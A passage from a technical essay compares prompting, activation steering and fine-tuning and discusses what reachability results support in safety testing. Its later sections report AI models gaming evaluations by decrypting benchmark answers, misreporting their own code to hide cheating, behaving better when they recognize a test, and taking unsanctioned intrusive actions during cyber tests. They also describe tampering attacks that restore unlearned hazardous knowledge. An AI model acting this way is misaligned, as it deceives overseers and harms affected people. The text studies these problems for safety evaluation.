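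LoRA therefore has the higher limit when min(t, r) exceeds m. If a context has 500 independent vectors, a rank-64 LoRA can add up to 64 directions, while a 16-vector prefix can add only up to 16. A 256-vector prefix can add up to 256, which is more than the LoRA can.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate the limit with a context of rank one. Suppose the two tokens in a context have the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), and the layer should output (0, 1, 0) for the first token and (0, 0, 1) for the second. However the value matrix is changed, it maps the first token to some vector v and the second to −v. All weighted averages of v and −v lie on one line through the origin, and no such line contains both targets. Raising the LoRA rank doesn't help, and neither does changing the queries and keys.

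A prefix of two vectors can bring the outputs close to the targets. One vector has the key (10, 0, 0) and the value (0, 1, 0), and the other has the key (−10, 0, 0) and the value (0, 0, 1). If each token's query and key equal its own vector and the attention scores are unscaled, each token gives more than 99.9% of its attention to the correct prefix vector. Larger keys bring the outputs as close to the targets as desired.

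Gupta and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on worked reasoning examples. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, prefix tuning scored 41.92% (83 correct answers, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points), ahead of both LoRA and full fine-tuning. On 60 problems from two years of AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, prefix tuning stayed near the untrained model's 13%, while weight training lowered the score to about 10%, a difference of about two problems. The researchers suggest that none of the methods helped on AIME because the training data excluded examples longer than 4,096 tokens.

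Their LoRA changed only the key and value matrices in the attention layers. In Tan and colleagues' capacity tests, LoRA stored much less in attention layers than in MLP layers, so applying it to the MLP layers might have worked better.

The theorem doesn't rank whole models, for three reasons:

- It fixes the context. A prefix offers the same m value vectors for every text, whereas LoRA can add different directions for different texts.
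- It covers one layer. An MLP can turn (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) into two independent vectors, which raises the context rank for the next attention layer from one to two.
- It counts directions in the values and ignores attention patterns. Within a layer, a prefix can't change how attention divides among the words of the text, but LoRA on the queries and keys can.

### A prompt as a temporary weight change

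A prompt leaves the weights alone, but for any single token its effect equals that of a particular weight change. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Learning without training* for attention followed by an MLP. At the current position, let attention output a without the prompt and a + δ with it. The MLP first multiplies this vector by W. Without the prompt, a changed matrix W + M gives the same result if

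(W + M)a = W(a + δ).

The smallest M for which Ma = Wδ, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is the rank-one matrix Wδaᵀ/|a|². A residual connection also requires an added vector.

The catch is that M depends on the token. Suppose W leaves vectors unchanged and the prompt has these effects at three positions:

| Attention output without the prompt | Shift caused by the prompt | Shift from the best single matrix |
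|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (−0.33, 1.33) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.67, −0.67) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.33, 0.67) |

One matrix can produce the first two shifts exactly, but it then shifts (1, 1) by their sum, (1, 2), instead of leaving it unchanged. The last column shows the least-squares fit, computed with a formula from *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025). According to a theorem in that paper, the best matrix is unique exactly when the attention outputs span the whole space.

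Dherin and colleagues tested such a compromise on a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression. As they fitted the matrix to more queries, up to 100, the results it produced on new queries approached those of the model with the full prompt. This is encouraging for compressing prompts, but the model they tested is much simpler than a chatbot.

The exact version extends to full-size models. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves it layer by layer for models with gated MLPs and no bias terms. The method makes rank-one changes to W_g and W_u and rescales the MLP's output, which works as long as no entry of that output is exactly zero. In Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, the patched model without the prompt gave almost the same logits as the original model with the prompt. *A Simple Generalisation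 of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) covers every position in the sequence, each with its own rank-one update.

Goldwaser and colleagues computed these patches by first running the original model with the prompt, and repeated this for every new token. An operator therefore can't use the equivalence to store a prompt in the weights once and then delete it. Dherin and colleagues conclude that, in general, a single fixed update can't represent a context exactly.

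They also describe the sequence of updates, one for each prompt token, as a form of gradient descent. They concede that any series of additions can be written this way, so the description alone doesn't show that a model learns from its prompt the way it learns in training. Their regression model provides better evidence, because its implicit updates pointed in nearly the same direction as the updates from fine-tuning on the same examples.

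### Four ways to limit a weight change

People limit weight changes by capping the number of trained parameters, training examples or training steps, or by capping how far the outputs diverge from the original model's, but each of these limits leaves other aspects of the change unrestricted.

| Budget | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | 13 numbers | How many weights change, and how much |
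| Training examples | 100 answered questions | How often training repeats them |
| Training steps | 100 updates | How large each update is |
| Average divergence | 0.01 per reply | How much the model changes on rare texts |

The usual measure of divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(new probability/original probability) over the new model's replies. A limit on it works equally well for prompts and steering, because it compares only outputs. If the original model gives a reply with a probability of one in a million, making that reply certain produces a divergence of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. But if the new model makes this change for only one text in 1,000 and otherwise stays the same, the average divergence across texts is only about 0.014.

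The number of trained parameters can be very small. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) build each matrix's update from fixed components, some taken from the matrix's own singular value decomposition and others random. They train only the multipliers that combine these components, and several matrices share each multiplier. Thirteen 16-bit multipliers hold 208 bits, about as much as a 13-token prompt, yet they change weight matrices in every layer.

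The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The first and last rows come from an earlier study by other researchers.

| Trained numbers | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 78.0% | 16.7% | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

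Training just 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the average improvement from full fine-tuning. In a separate experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, training 13 numbers raised the score from 76% to 91% with reinforcement learning, but only to 83% with supervised training. Part of the 15-point gain may come from learning to answer in the expected format, because the same model scored 88.2% on this benchmark in the earlier study without this training.

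Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning needs fewer parameters than supervised training because its signal is cleaner. The reward for each sampled answer carries at most one bit of information, which is about the task. A worked solution contains far more information, much of it about wording, and supervised training pushes the model to store all of it. This explanation also fits Tan and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning stored none of the secrets that their model rarely produced.

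### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

An update of 208 bits can't hold solutions to thousands of word problems, so most of the ability must already have been in the model. Researchers call drawing out an existing ability elicitation, as opposed to teaching the model something new. This may be especially easy with Qwen, since its original training may have included similar problems. Llama models needed more trained parameters for comparable gains.

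*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) finds the same pattern with parameters picked at random. Training 10 to 100 of them closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. These counts are upper bounds, because a better choice of parameters or a better training method might need fewer.

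Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model that has an ability but doesn't use it can score the same on a test before training as one that lacks it. To tell the two cases apart, they propose measuring how much the model has to learn. During the first pass through the training examples, they record how many bits the model needs to encode each correct answer before training on it. From each of these numbers, they subtract the average number of bits that the fully trained model needs on new examples. The sum of these differences is the excess description length.

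Suppose the untrained model needs 6 bits per answer and the trained one needs 1. If a single example is enough to train it, the excess is 5 bits. If the number of bits per answer falls steadily over 1,000 examples, the excess averages 2.5 bits per example and totals about 2,500 bits.

Donoway and colleagues use toy models to explain the difference. If a model already contains many possible rules, one example may be enough to show which rule applies. But if a task requires 100 separate facts and each example teaches one at random, seeing them all takes about 519 examples on average. Learning the answer format also produces a quick early improvement, which can confuse the measurement, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

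*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to several model families and reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In controlled experiments, the pattern depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge. Researchers can also check such methods on models whose abilities are known. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) train models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password.

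If a tiny update produces an ability, the model very probably had most of it already. If the ability takes a large update, that is weaker evidence that it was missing, because the training method may be inefficient. Morris and colleagues found that supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large as reinforcement learning did to reach the same score on mathematics. Excess description length also depends on the training algorithm, so a poor algorithm can make eliciting an existing ability look like teaching a new one.

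Nor does a tiny update show that a prompt with as many possible settings would work.

### Which reachable sets contain others

If no budget limits them, weight changes can produce almost any answer to one given text. Suppose the answer has n tokens, and the last MLP's hidden vectors m at the n positions that predict them are linearly independent. Then, for any desired final activations at those positions, some W_d produces them, provided that the MLP's output is added directly to the residual stream. Any n-token answer is therefore reachable if the output layer can rank each of its tokens first. The new W_d also affects every other text, so the argument doesn't extend to a whole policy.

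The table lists the inclusions that hold exactly, with their conditions.

| Everything reachable with | is also reachable with | if |
|---|---|---|
| A text prompt | A soft prompt or a prefix | They have as many positions, with no other limit |
| A steering vector at every position | A fixed weight change | The model has a bias term at that point |
| Projection steering in all layers | A fixed weight change | It edits every matrix that writes to the residual stream |
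| A text prompt | Weight changes recomputed for each token | Goldwaser and colleagues' conditions hold in every layer |
| Prompts or steering, for one text | A fixed weight change of any size | The last MLP's hidden vectors are linearly independent, as above |

*ReasonCACHE*'s comparison of LoRA and prefixes isn't in the table because it concerns value directions and not outputs.

Any of these inclusions can fail under a budget. A steering vector with 4,096 freely chosen numbers corresponds to a bias change of the same size, so an update with only 13 trained numbers can't reproduce every such vector.

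Even without budgets, weight changes can reach some outputs that prompts and steering vectors cannot. For example, changing the output layer can make greedy decoding choose a token that the original layer could never rank first.

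## Measured comparisons of prompting, steering and fine-tuning

Whether one method's reachable set contains another's doesn't predict which method works better in practice. Researchers test this by applying several methods to the same behaviors, with one fixed recipe per method (such as averaging the activations on 72 examples), and comparing the average scores. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) observes that such comparisons rarely include fine-tuning, although several recent ones do.

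### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that many later studies use. It contains 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, a method has to make Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B work the concept into its answers to ten general instructions. A language model gives each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for expressing the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which low scores pull down sharply. An answer with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets 1.5, and an answer that leaves out the concept gets 0 however good it is otherwise.

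The budgets differed by method. Most steering methods learned from 144 examples per concept, 72 of which expressed the concept, and fine-tuning used only those 72. For steering, Wu and colleagues also tried 14 strengths on five of the instructions and tested the best strength on the other five. For prompting, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept, with no selection afterwards. The table gives the scores for concepts from layer 20, where the steering methods also acted.

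| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT, a trained low-rank change to activations | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | Not tested |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and produce the concept | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Vector from a sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Vector trained only to make the example answers likely | 0.001 | 0.024 |

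A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction. On the smaller model, prompting, LoReFT and full fine-tuning score almost the same, though the full fine-tuning score covers only 20 concepts. On the larger model, prompting is well ahead. Its score is about 0.34 higher than on the smaller model, while LoRA's is slightly lower.

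### Three levels of detail

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering still works as the target becomes more specific. Its benchmark, SteerEval, covers personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of specificity, with eight concepts per domain at each level. For example, an answer might have to express autonomy at the first level, do so through self-directed choice at the second, and contain the word "self-authored" at the third.

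A language model again scores the concept, relevance and fluency, but from 0 to 4. An answer with 2, 4 and 4 points has a harmonic mean of 3.0, so an answer can score near 3 even if it expresses the concept only partly. For each concept, the trained steering method, RePS, learns a vector from 70 pairs of matching and non-matching answers. The researchers chose the steering strengths on separate validation questions. The table averages their results over the three domains and three models, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

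| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three example pairs | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS vector | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Prompting stays near 3 throughout. RePS roughly matches the plain prompt at the first level and falls far behind at the third. It also beat both prompts in one second-level case, personality on Gemma, by 3.48 to 3.27 and 3.21. By domain, RePS averages 2.48 for personality, 2.22 for sentiment and 2.25 for language features. (The paper's text gives 2.43, 2.37 and 2.25, which don't all agree with its own table.)

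The low scores for exact wording don't mean that steering can't produce those words. But a fixed vector pushes the model toward "self-authored" at every position, while a fluent answer needs the word only once or twice. A prompt can name the word and leave its placement to the model.

### Steering that imitates a prompt

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how much a prompt changes a model's activations at each token. They had a model write an answer under a prompt that asked for a trait such as sycophancy. They then ran the same answer through the model with and without the prompt and subtracted the activations token by token. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, so a steering vector of constant strength reproduces the prompt's effect poorly.

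The replacement for the prompt adds αλ(h)z to the activation h, where z is a fixed direction, α sets the overall strength, and λ(h) = max(0, h·w + b) varies with the activation. With w = (1, 0) and b = −1, λ is 2 for an activation of (3, 1) and 0 for an activation of (0.5, 1). z, w and b were trained to reproduce the activations that the prompt causes, using only answers in which the prompt had worked.

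They tested this on three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Because stronger steering usually makes text less coherent, they adjusted α until the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. The table gives the average trait score, out of 100, at that point.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
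| Imitation with constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Imitation with varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Imitation with constant strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Imitation with varying strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the steering strength clearly helps when steering acts at one layer. It makes little difference when steering can act at all layers, perhaps because steering at later layers can correct for a vector applied too evenly at earlier ones. Training the vectors to imitate prompted activations and applying them at every layer closed most of the gap between steering and prompting.

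On AxBench, the all-layer version with varying strength outscored prompting on both Gemma models, with 0.871 on the smaller and 1.120 on the larger. Its lead on the larger model was only 0.045, which is not much bigger than the variation between runs. *DIAL* (2026) repeated the prompting test on the same 500 concepts and got a score of 1.049 instead of 1.075.

The imitation was less successful with formatting instructions. On Gemma-2-9B, the prompt produced the right format 85.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the best imitation. Some of these instructions specify a number of sections, which can't be passed to a vector trained for "several sections". Combining the prompt with single-layer steering worked best, raising the success rate across four models from 62–86% to 83–93%, with some loss of coherence.

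### Side effects change the ranking

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (*Does Steering Break Your Model?*, 2026) compared 23 methods, including LoRA and full fine-tuning, on the two Gemma models. They retrained the methods on new example answers for 500 concepts. The table gives changes in score relative to the unmodified Gemma-2-2B for English instructions, with each score on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
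|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Full fine-tuning (13 concepts) | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Imitation with varying strength, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

LoRA, full fine-tuning and the imitation method all beat the prompt on concept score alone, but the prompt compares much better when relevance also counts. Yang and colleagues also averaged eleven measures of damage, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias and wrongful refusals. Every steering method with a higher concept score than the prompt also had a larger average loss. For the imitation method, the loss was 11% of the measures' range on the smaller model and 12% on the larger.

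The ranking also depends on whether the aim is to add or remove something. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, tested four models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each with and without instruction tuning. Simple prompts and a rank-2 LoRA trained for 30 steps did better than three steering methods at adding one of 60 concepts, such as carrots, but all three steering methods did better at removing toxicity. The researchers point out that more carefully optimized prompts might have done better at removal.

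They also found that steering barely added concepts to the instruction-tuned models. This is unlikely to be a limit on what steering can reach, because the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models in the other comparisons were also instruction-tuned and responded strongly to some vectors.

Two other studies found that steering outperformed LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B. In *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), steering gave more truthful answers when both methods had few training examples. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), steering with a strength that varied by layer gave more honest answers. Both papers introduced a steering method and used LoRA as a baseline, so the steering may have been tuned more carefully.

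### Steering only the start of an answer

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked whether steering could act only at the start, as a prompt does. They first proved that changing the vector of an existing token can have exactly the same effect in a single attention head as adding a prompt token.

Suppose the existing token has an attention weight of 1 and a value of (1, 0), and the prompt token would have a weight of 3 and a value of (0, 1). Together they have a total weight of 4 and an average value of (0.25, 0.75). Steering can give the existing token that weight and value. This requires a direction that changes the token's attention score but not its value. Such a direction exists under a mild condition on the model's weights. The proof holds the other tokens' vectors fixed and covers one later position at a time. The same change works for some other positions, but there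 may be no change that matches the prompt token's effect across many heads.

They then steered four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, either throughout the answer or only at its start. The shortest version steered only the last token of the prompt. The behaviors were refusal of harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness and two formats for the final answer to a math problem. For each method, they chose the layer and strength that gave the most control on 50 tuning examples while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's accuracy on a knowledge or math test.

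Steering only one or five tokens often kept most of the control of continuous steering and usually reduced accuracy less. In one example, steering the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry" and then write a refusal without further steering. Early steering also changed how models formatted an answer that came after a long passage of reasoning. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and the common boxed format for answers, while steering did better on refusals and on plain-text answers, which go against the models' tendency to box answers.

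Adding a stronger steering vector at one token can partly replace adding weaker ones at many tokens. If five tokens receive equal attention and each gets an addition of strength 0.1, a single addition of strength 0.5 at one of them has about the same effect on the attention output, assuming the additions hardly change the attention weights. A steering budget should therefore count the number of positions as well as vector length.

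The experiment tested ordinary vector addition only at strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average activation length. These widely spaced strengths are a weakness because continuous steering may work best somewhere between 0.1 and 1. If so, the results would understate how well it can work.

### High scores and large reachable sets

Each of these scores measures how well one recipe finds a working intervention, not whether a working intervention exists within the budget. For example, in the AxBench results for Gemma-2-9B, several methods add a multiple of one vector at layer 20 during generation. With no limit on the vector, these methods all have the same reachable set, but their scores range from 0.024 for the vector in the last row of the AxBench table to 0.903 for a constant-strength vector that Heyman and Vandeputte trained to imitate prompts.

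Sparse autoencoders also did better with an improved method. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervision to select and label the features and got close to LoRA's score on AxBench.

A method with a larger reachable set can still score lower. Heyman and Vandeputte's varying-strength formula includes constant strength as a special case, with w = 0 and b = 1. When they trained both versions at all layers to make the example answers likely, the constant-strength version scored 0.792 on Gemma-2-2B and the varying-strength version scored 0.690. The varying-strength version could have used the same settings as the constant one, but training didn't lead to settings that scored as well.

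More search can reverse a ranking. Suppose a benchmark has two target behaviors. Method A can reach only the first and finds it every time, so it scores 50%. Method B can reach both but finds each in 40% of training runs, so its expected score is 40%. If both methods get ten runs per behavior and keep the best, B's expected score rises to 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%, while A's stays at 50%.

Averages also don't show which behaviors each method reaches. If prompts reach 70 of 100 behaviors and steering reaches 60, steering may reach none of the 30 that prompts miss, or all of them.

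### A fair comparison of reachable sets

Some studies already meet some of the requirements for a fair comparison. *Steer2Edit* (2026) trains its fine-tuning baselines on the same data used to derive the steering vectors, with comparable training budgets, and reports full trade-off curves. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses rank one for every method and applies each method at every token. By contrast, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) prompted GPT-4 but steered and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, so differences between prompting and the other two methods could be partly due to the model.

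An experiment on reachable sets would use one model and change four things about the usual design.

The researchers would fix the behaviors, the scorer and the starting texts in advance and use the same ones for every method. An intervention might count as reaching a behavior if the model shows it in its answers to at least 90 of 100 new questions. This test gives a yes or no for each behavior instead of an average score, and it applies to any method, as *GenCtrl*'s definitions do.

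Counting bits can mislead, so researchers could instead match the budgets for prompting, steering and fine-tuning by limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's answers. They could also add unrelated questions to catch changes that don't show up in the average. Repeating the test at several limits would show whether the ranking of the three methods depends on the budget.

A fair comparison would give each method the same examples, computing time and number of restarts. AxBench chose among 14 steering strengths for each concept but used a single prompt. A fair test would also optimize the prompts, using gradients if the other methods use them.

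Answers would have to meet fixed minimums for relevance and fluency, and the model would have to keep most of its accuracy on other tasks. Zhu and Zhu's 80% rule is one such minimum. A harmonic mean doesn't enforce a minimum, because a higher concept score can offset a loss of fluency.

The results would show which behaviors both methods reached, which only one reached and which neither reached. Only the successes would be conclusive, apart from sampling error in the 100 questions, because a search can miss a prompt or steering change that works. The experiment should also test prompts and steering together, because the combination did better than either alone on formatting instructions and may reach behaviors that neither reaches separately.

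## What reachability results support in safety testing and monitoring

Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe to release because nobody can make it do some harmful thing, X. If their evidence is a set of tests in which X never appeared, the argument needs three premises:

- The readout registers X whenever the model does X.
- The search would have found a working intervention if one existed within the budget.
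- The tests covered the interventions and starting texts that deployment allows.

### How each premise can fail

BrowseComp is a benchmark of how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognized the benchmark and decrypted its answers. A readout that counts correct answers would wrongly count these cases as successful web research.

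A readout can also miss misbehavior. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes running Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat. The grader flagged some solutions that looked honest, and peralice at first suspected bugs in the grader. But the model had misreported the numbers in its own code, so anyone who read only its descriptions would have missed the cheating.

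The second premise can fail even when the search covers a fixed set of records. Researchers can eventually read all of those, though they can't try every prompt. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search for cases where Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases, but it had overlooked some transcripts in which the model had internet access, and these contained a fourth. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

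The third premise fails if the tests look different from real use. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, Fable 5.2's cheating rate on one task fell from 34% to 7%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work, but they show that one sentence in the initial state can greatly change how often a model cheats.

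### What successes and failures prove

A single success proves that an output is reachable. In a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. Later runs without such actions, however many, would not show that the behavior is unreachable.

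The proof applies only to the conditions of the test. AISI deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The nine runs therefore don't show that a customer could get the same behavior from a model with those safeguards.

If none of the 43 runs had shown the behavior, AISI could have been 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 7% of such runs. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 3 million runs without the behavior. Even then, the limit would apply only to runs sampled in the same way.

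Incidents can also weaken a broader safety argument. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### Testing with internal access

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing language models by changing their activations and weights, even if users can only send text. Testers would use the results as a cautious estimate of what untried prompts could make the model do. This would provide a safety margin, similar to designing buildings to withstand much heavier loads than expected.

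They tested this on 65 models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. To make 64 of them, they used eight methods to remove knowledge of biology that could help someone do harm from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and saved eight versions from each method. The other was a public model. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five text attacks and six internal ones: two kinds of activation change, pruning (which deletes some of the weights), and three kinds of fine-tuning, one of which used only harmless text.

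The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions that five of the models answered correctly. Guessing would give 25%.

| Model | No attack | Best text attack | Best internal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without unlearning | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Random misdirection | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 |

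Representation rerouting would seem to have removed the knowledge almost completely if it were tested only with text attacks. Internal attacks restored most of the original score, and the fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 training steps. Tamper attack resistance withstood the attacks best, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model often couldn't write fluent text. *TamperBench* (2026), a later toolkit for such tests, measures general ability as well as harmfulness after each attack, which helps identify defenses that damage the model.

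On 64 of the 65 models Che and colleagues tested, the better of two fine-tuning attacks (LoRA and full fine-tuning) did at least as well as the best text attack. AISI then contributed its own text attacks, which it kept secret from the researchers who built the defenses. Fine-tuning matched or beat these on 60 models.

The five exceptions show that the estimate is not an upper bound. The original model, which is not among the 65, is also an exception. A text attack raised its score to 75%, while no internal attack got it above 71%. This can happen because fine-tuning was limited to 16 steps. The text attacks were also limited, because each had to add the same text to every question. Prompts tailored to single questions might do better, but they might also just force the right letter out of a model that lacks the relevant knowledge.

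Results from the less aggressive internal attacks were better predictors of which models would resist text attacks. Success with activation changes, pruning and harmless fine-tuning correlated with success with text attacks, although for AISI's attacks the correlation remained clear only for pruning and harmless fine-tuning. Che and colleagues also tried to predict the worst result from text attacks using the results of other attacks. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all the predictors were text attacks and 0.83 when they could include internal attacks.

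All 65 models descend from one 8-billion-parameter model, and most are successive versions from the same training runs, so they provide much less evidence than 65 independent models would. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine versions of Llama 3, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to beat text attacks, but nine models were too few to establish a correlation.

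### When an overestimate is useful

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra and colleagues prove that almost surely no prompt produces a steered state exactly, and they call for safety tests that keep internal and text attacks separate. Testers who rely on a successful internal attack may overestimate what users can do by typing.

How much a successful internal attack, one that changes a model's activations or weights, overestimates what users can do depends on their access. If anyone can download the weights, the attack directly tests what people can do with the model, so there is no overestimate. If users can only send text, a successful internal attack is a reason to search harder for a prompt that produces the same output. A failed internal attack is more reassuring than a failed prompt search alone, provided the attack was competent and left the model working.

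The overestimate misleads people who use it to compare models available only through a text interface. Suppose steering makes model A do X in 60% of tests and model B in 40%, while the best known prompts succeed 1% of the time on A and 20% on B. B is the riskier model to offer this way, although A looks worse under steering.

Fine-tuning can also give misleading test results by teaching a model something it didn't know. Che and colleagues trained on biology papers in some of their attacks, so part of the gain could be new knowledge. Most of it is more likely recovered knowledge, because the attacks used so few training steps.

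### Steering a model away from recognizing a test

Developers also use internal access to check whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. They find a direction in the activations that represents this recognition, steer against it and repeat the safety tests. If the model then behaves worse, its ordinary test results may be too favorable.

Anthropic used steering to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *Tim Hua's Shortform* explains that the researchers took some steering directions from sparse autoencoder features related to evaluations and others from contrasting texts, such as one that presents a scenario as fictional and one that presents it as real. Steering along these directions made the model mention less often that it might be in a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how steering affected the model's behavior in scenarios that tempt it to misbehave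 and in longer simulated conversations. Mishra and colleagues cite an 8% rate of misaligned behavior with one steering vector, compared with almost none in standard tests.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic extended the steering method to tests of deception, sycophancy and biology knowledge. The system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Results on other tests changed little. The suppression was incomplete, because steering reduced the model's written mentions of being tested more than its unstated recognition of it.

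The card offers two explanations for the increase. The model may be more willing to help with misuse when it doesn't suspect a test. Or suspicion of a test may be part of how it recognizes misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of the same requests in deployment. The steering experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because it removes the suspicion in both cases. Mowshowitz thinks the second explanation should be fairly easy to test. One way would be to put the same requests, without steering, into settings that look more like real use.

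Steering had different effects on later models. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary by hugobowne, reports that steering Claude Mythos Preview again increased cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even with steering, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without it. In Claude Opus 4.7, the same kind of steering raised deception more than it had in earlier models.

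By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting more evidence that models recognize tests. According to its card for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked this recognition to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives almost no information about whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to adjust the other results.

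Suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested doesn't always give a more pessimistic estimate. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* contrasts two findings. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model took fewer covert actions when it reasoned about being evaluated. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini took more unethical actions when it treated an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a hacking exercise. Steering such a model away from recognizing the scenario as artificial could make it behave better.

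Steering also puts the model in a state that real deployment would not produce, and it can damage the model in ways that change its behavior. Random vectors of the same length help control for this damage. Even then, the results estimate how the model behaves when it does not recognize that it is being tested, and don't bound the worst behavior a prompt could cause.

### Monitoring where an answer is heading

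Reachability can also help monitor a model while it writes. Suppose a car is moving at 20 meters per second and can slow down by at most 5 meters per second each second. It needs 40 meters to stop, so if a wall is 35 meters ahead, a crash is already unavoidable. The states from which a system can't avoid failure form what control theorists call a backward reachable tube. A monitor can use this set to warn of a crash before it happens, or use the set's boundary to brake in time to avoid one.

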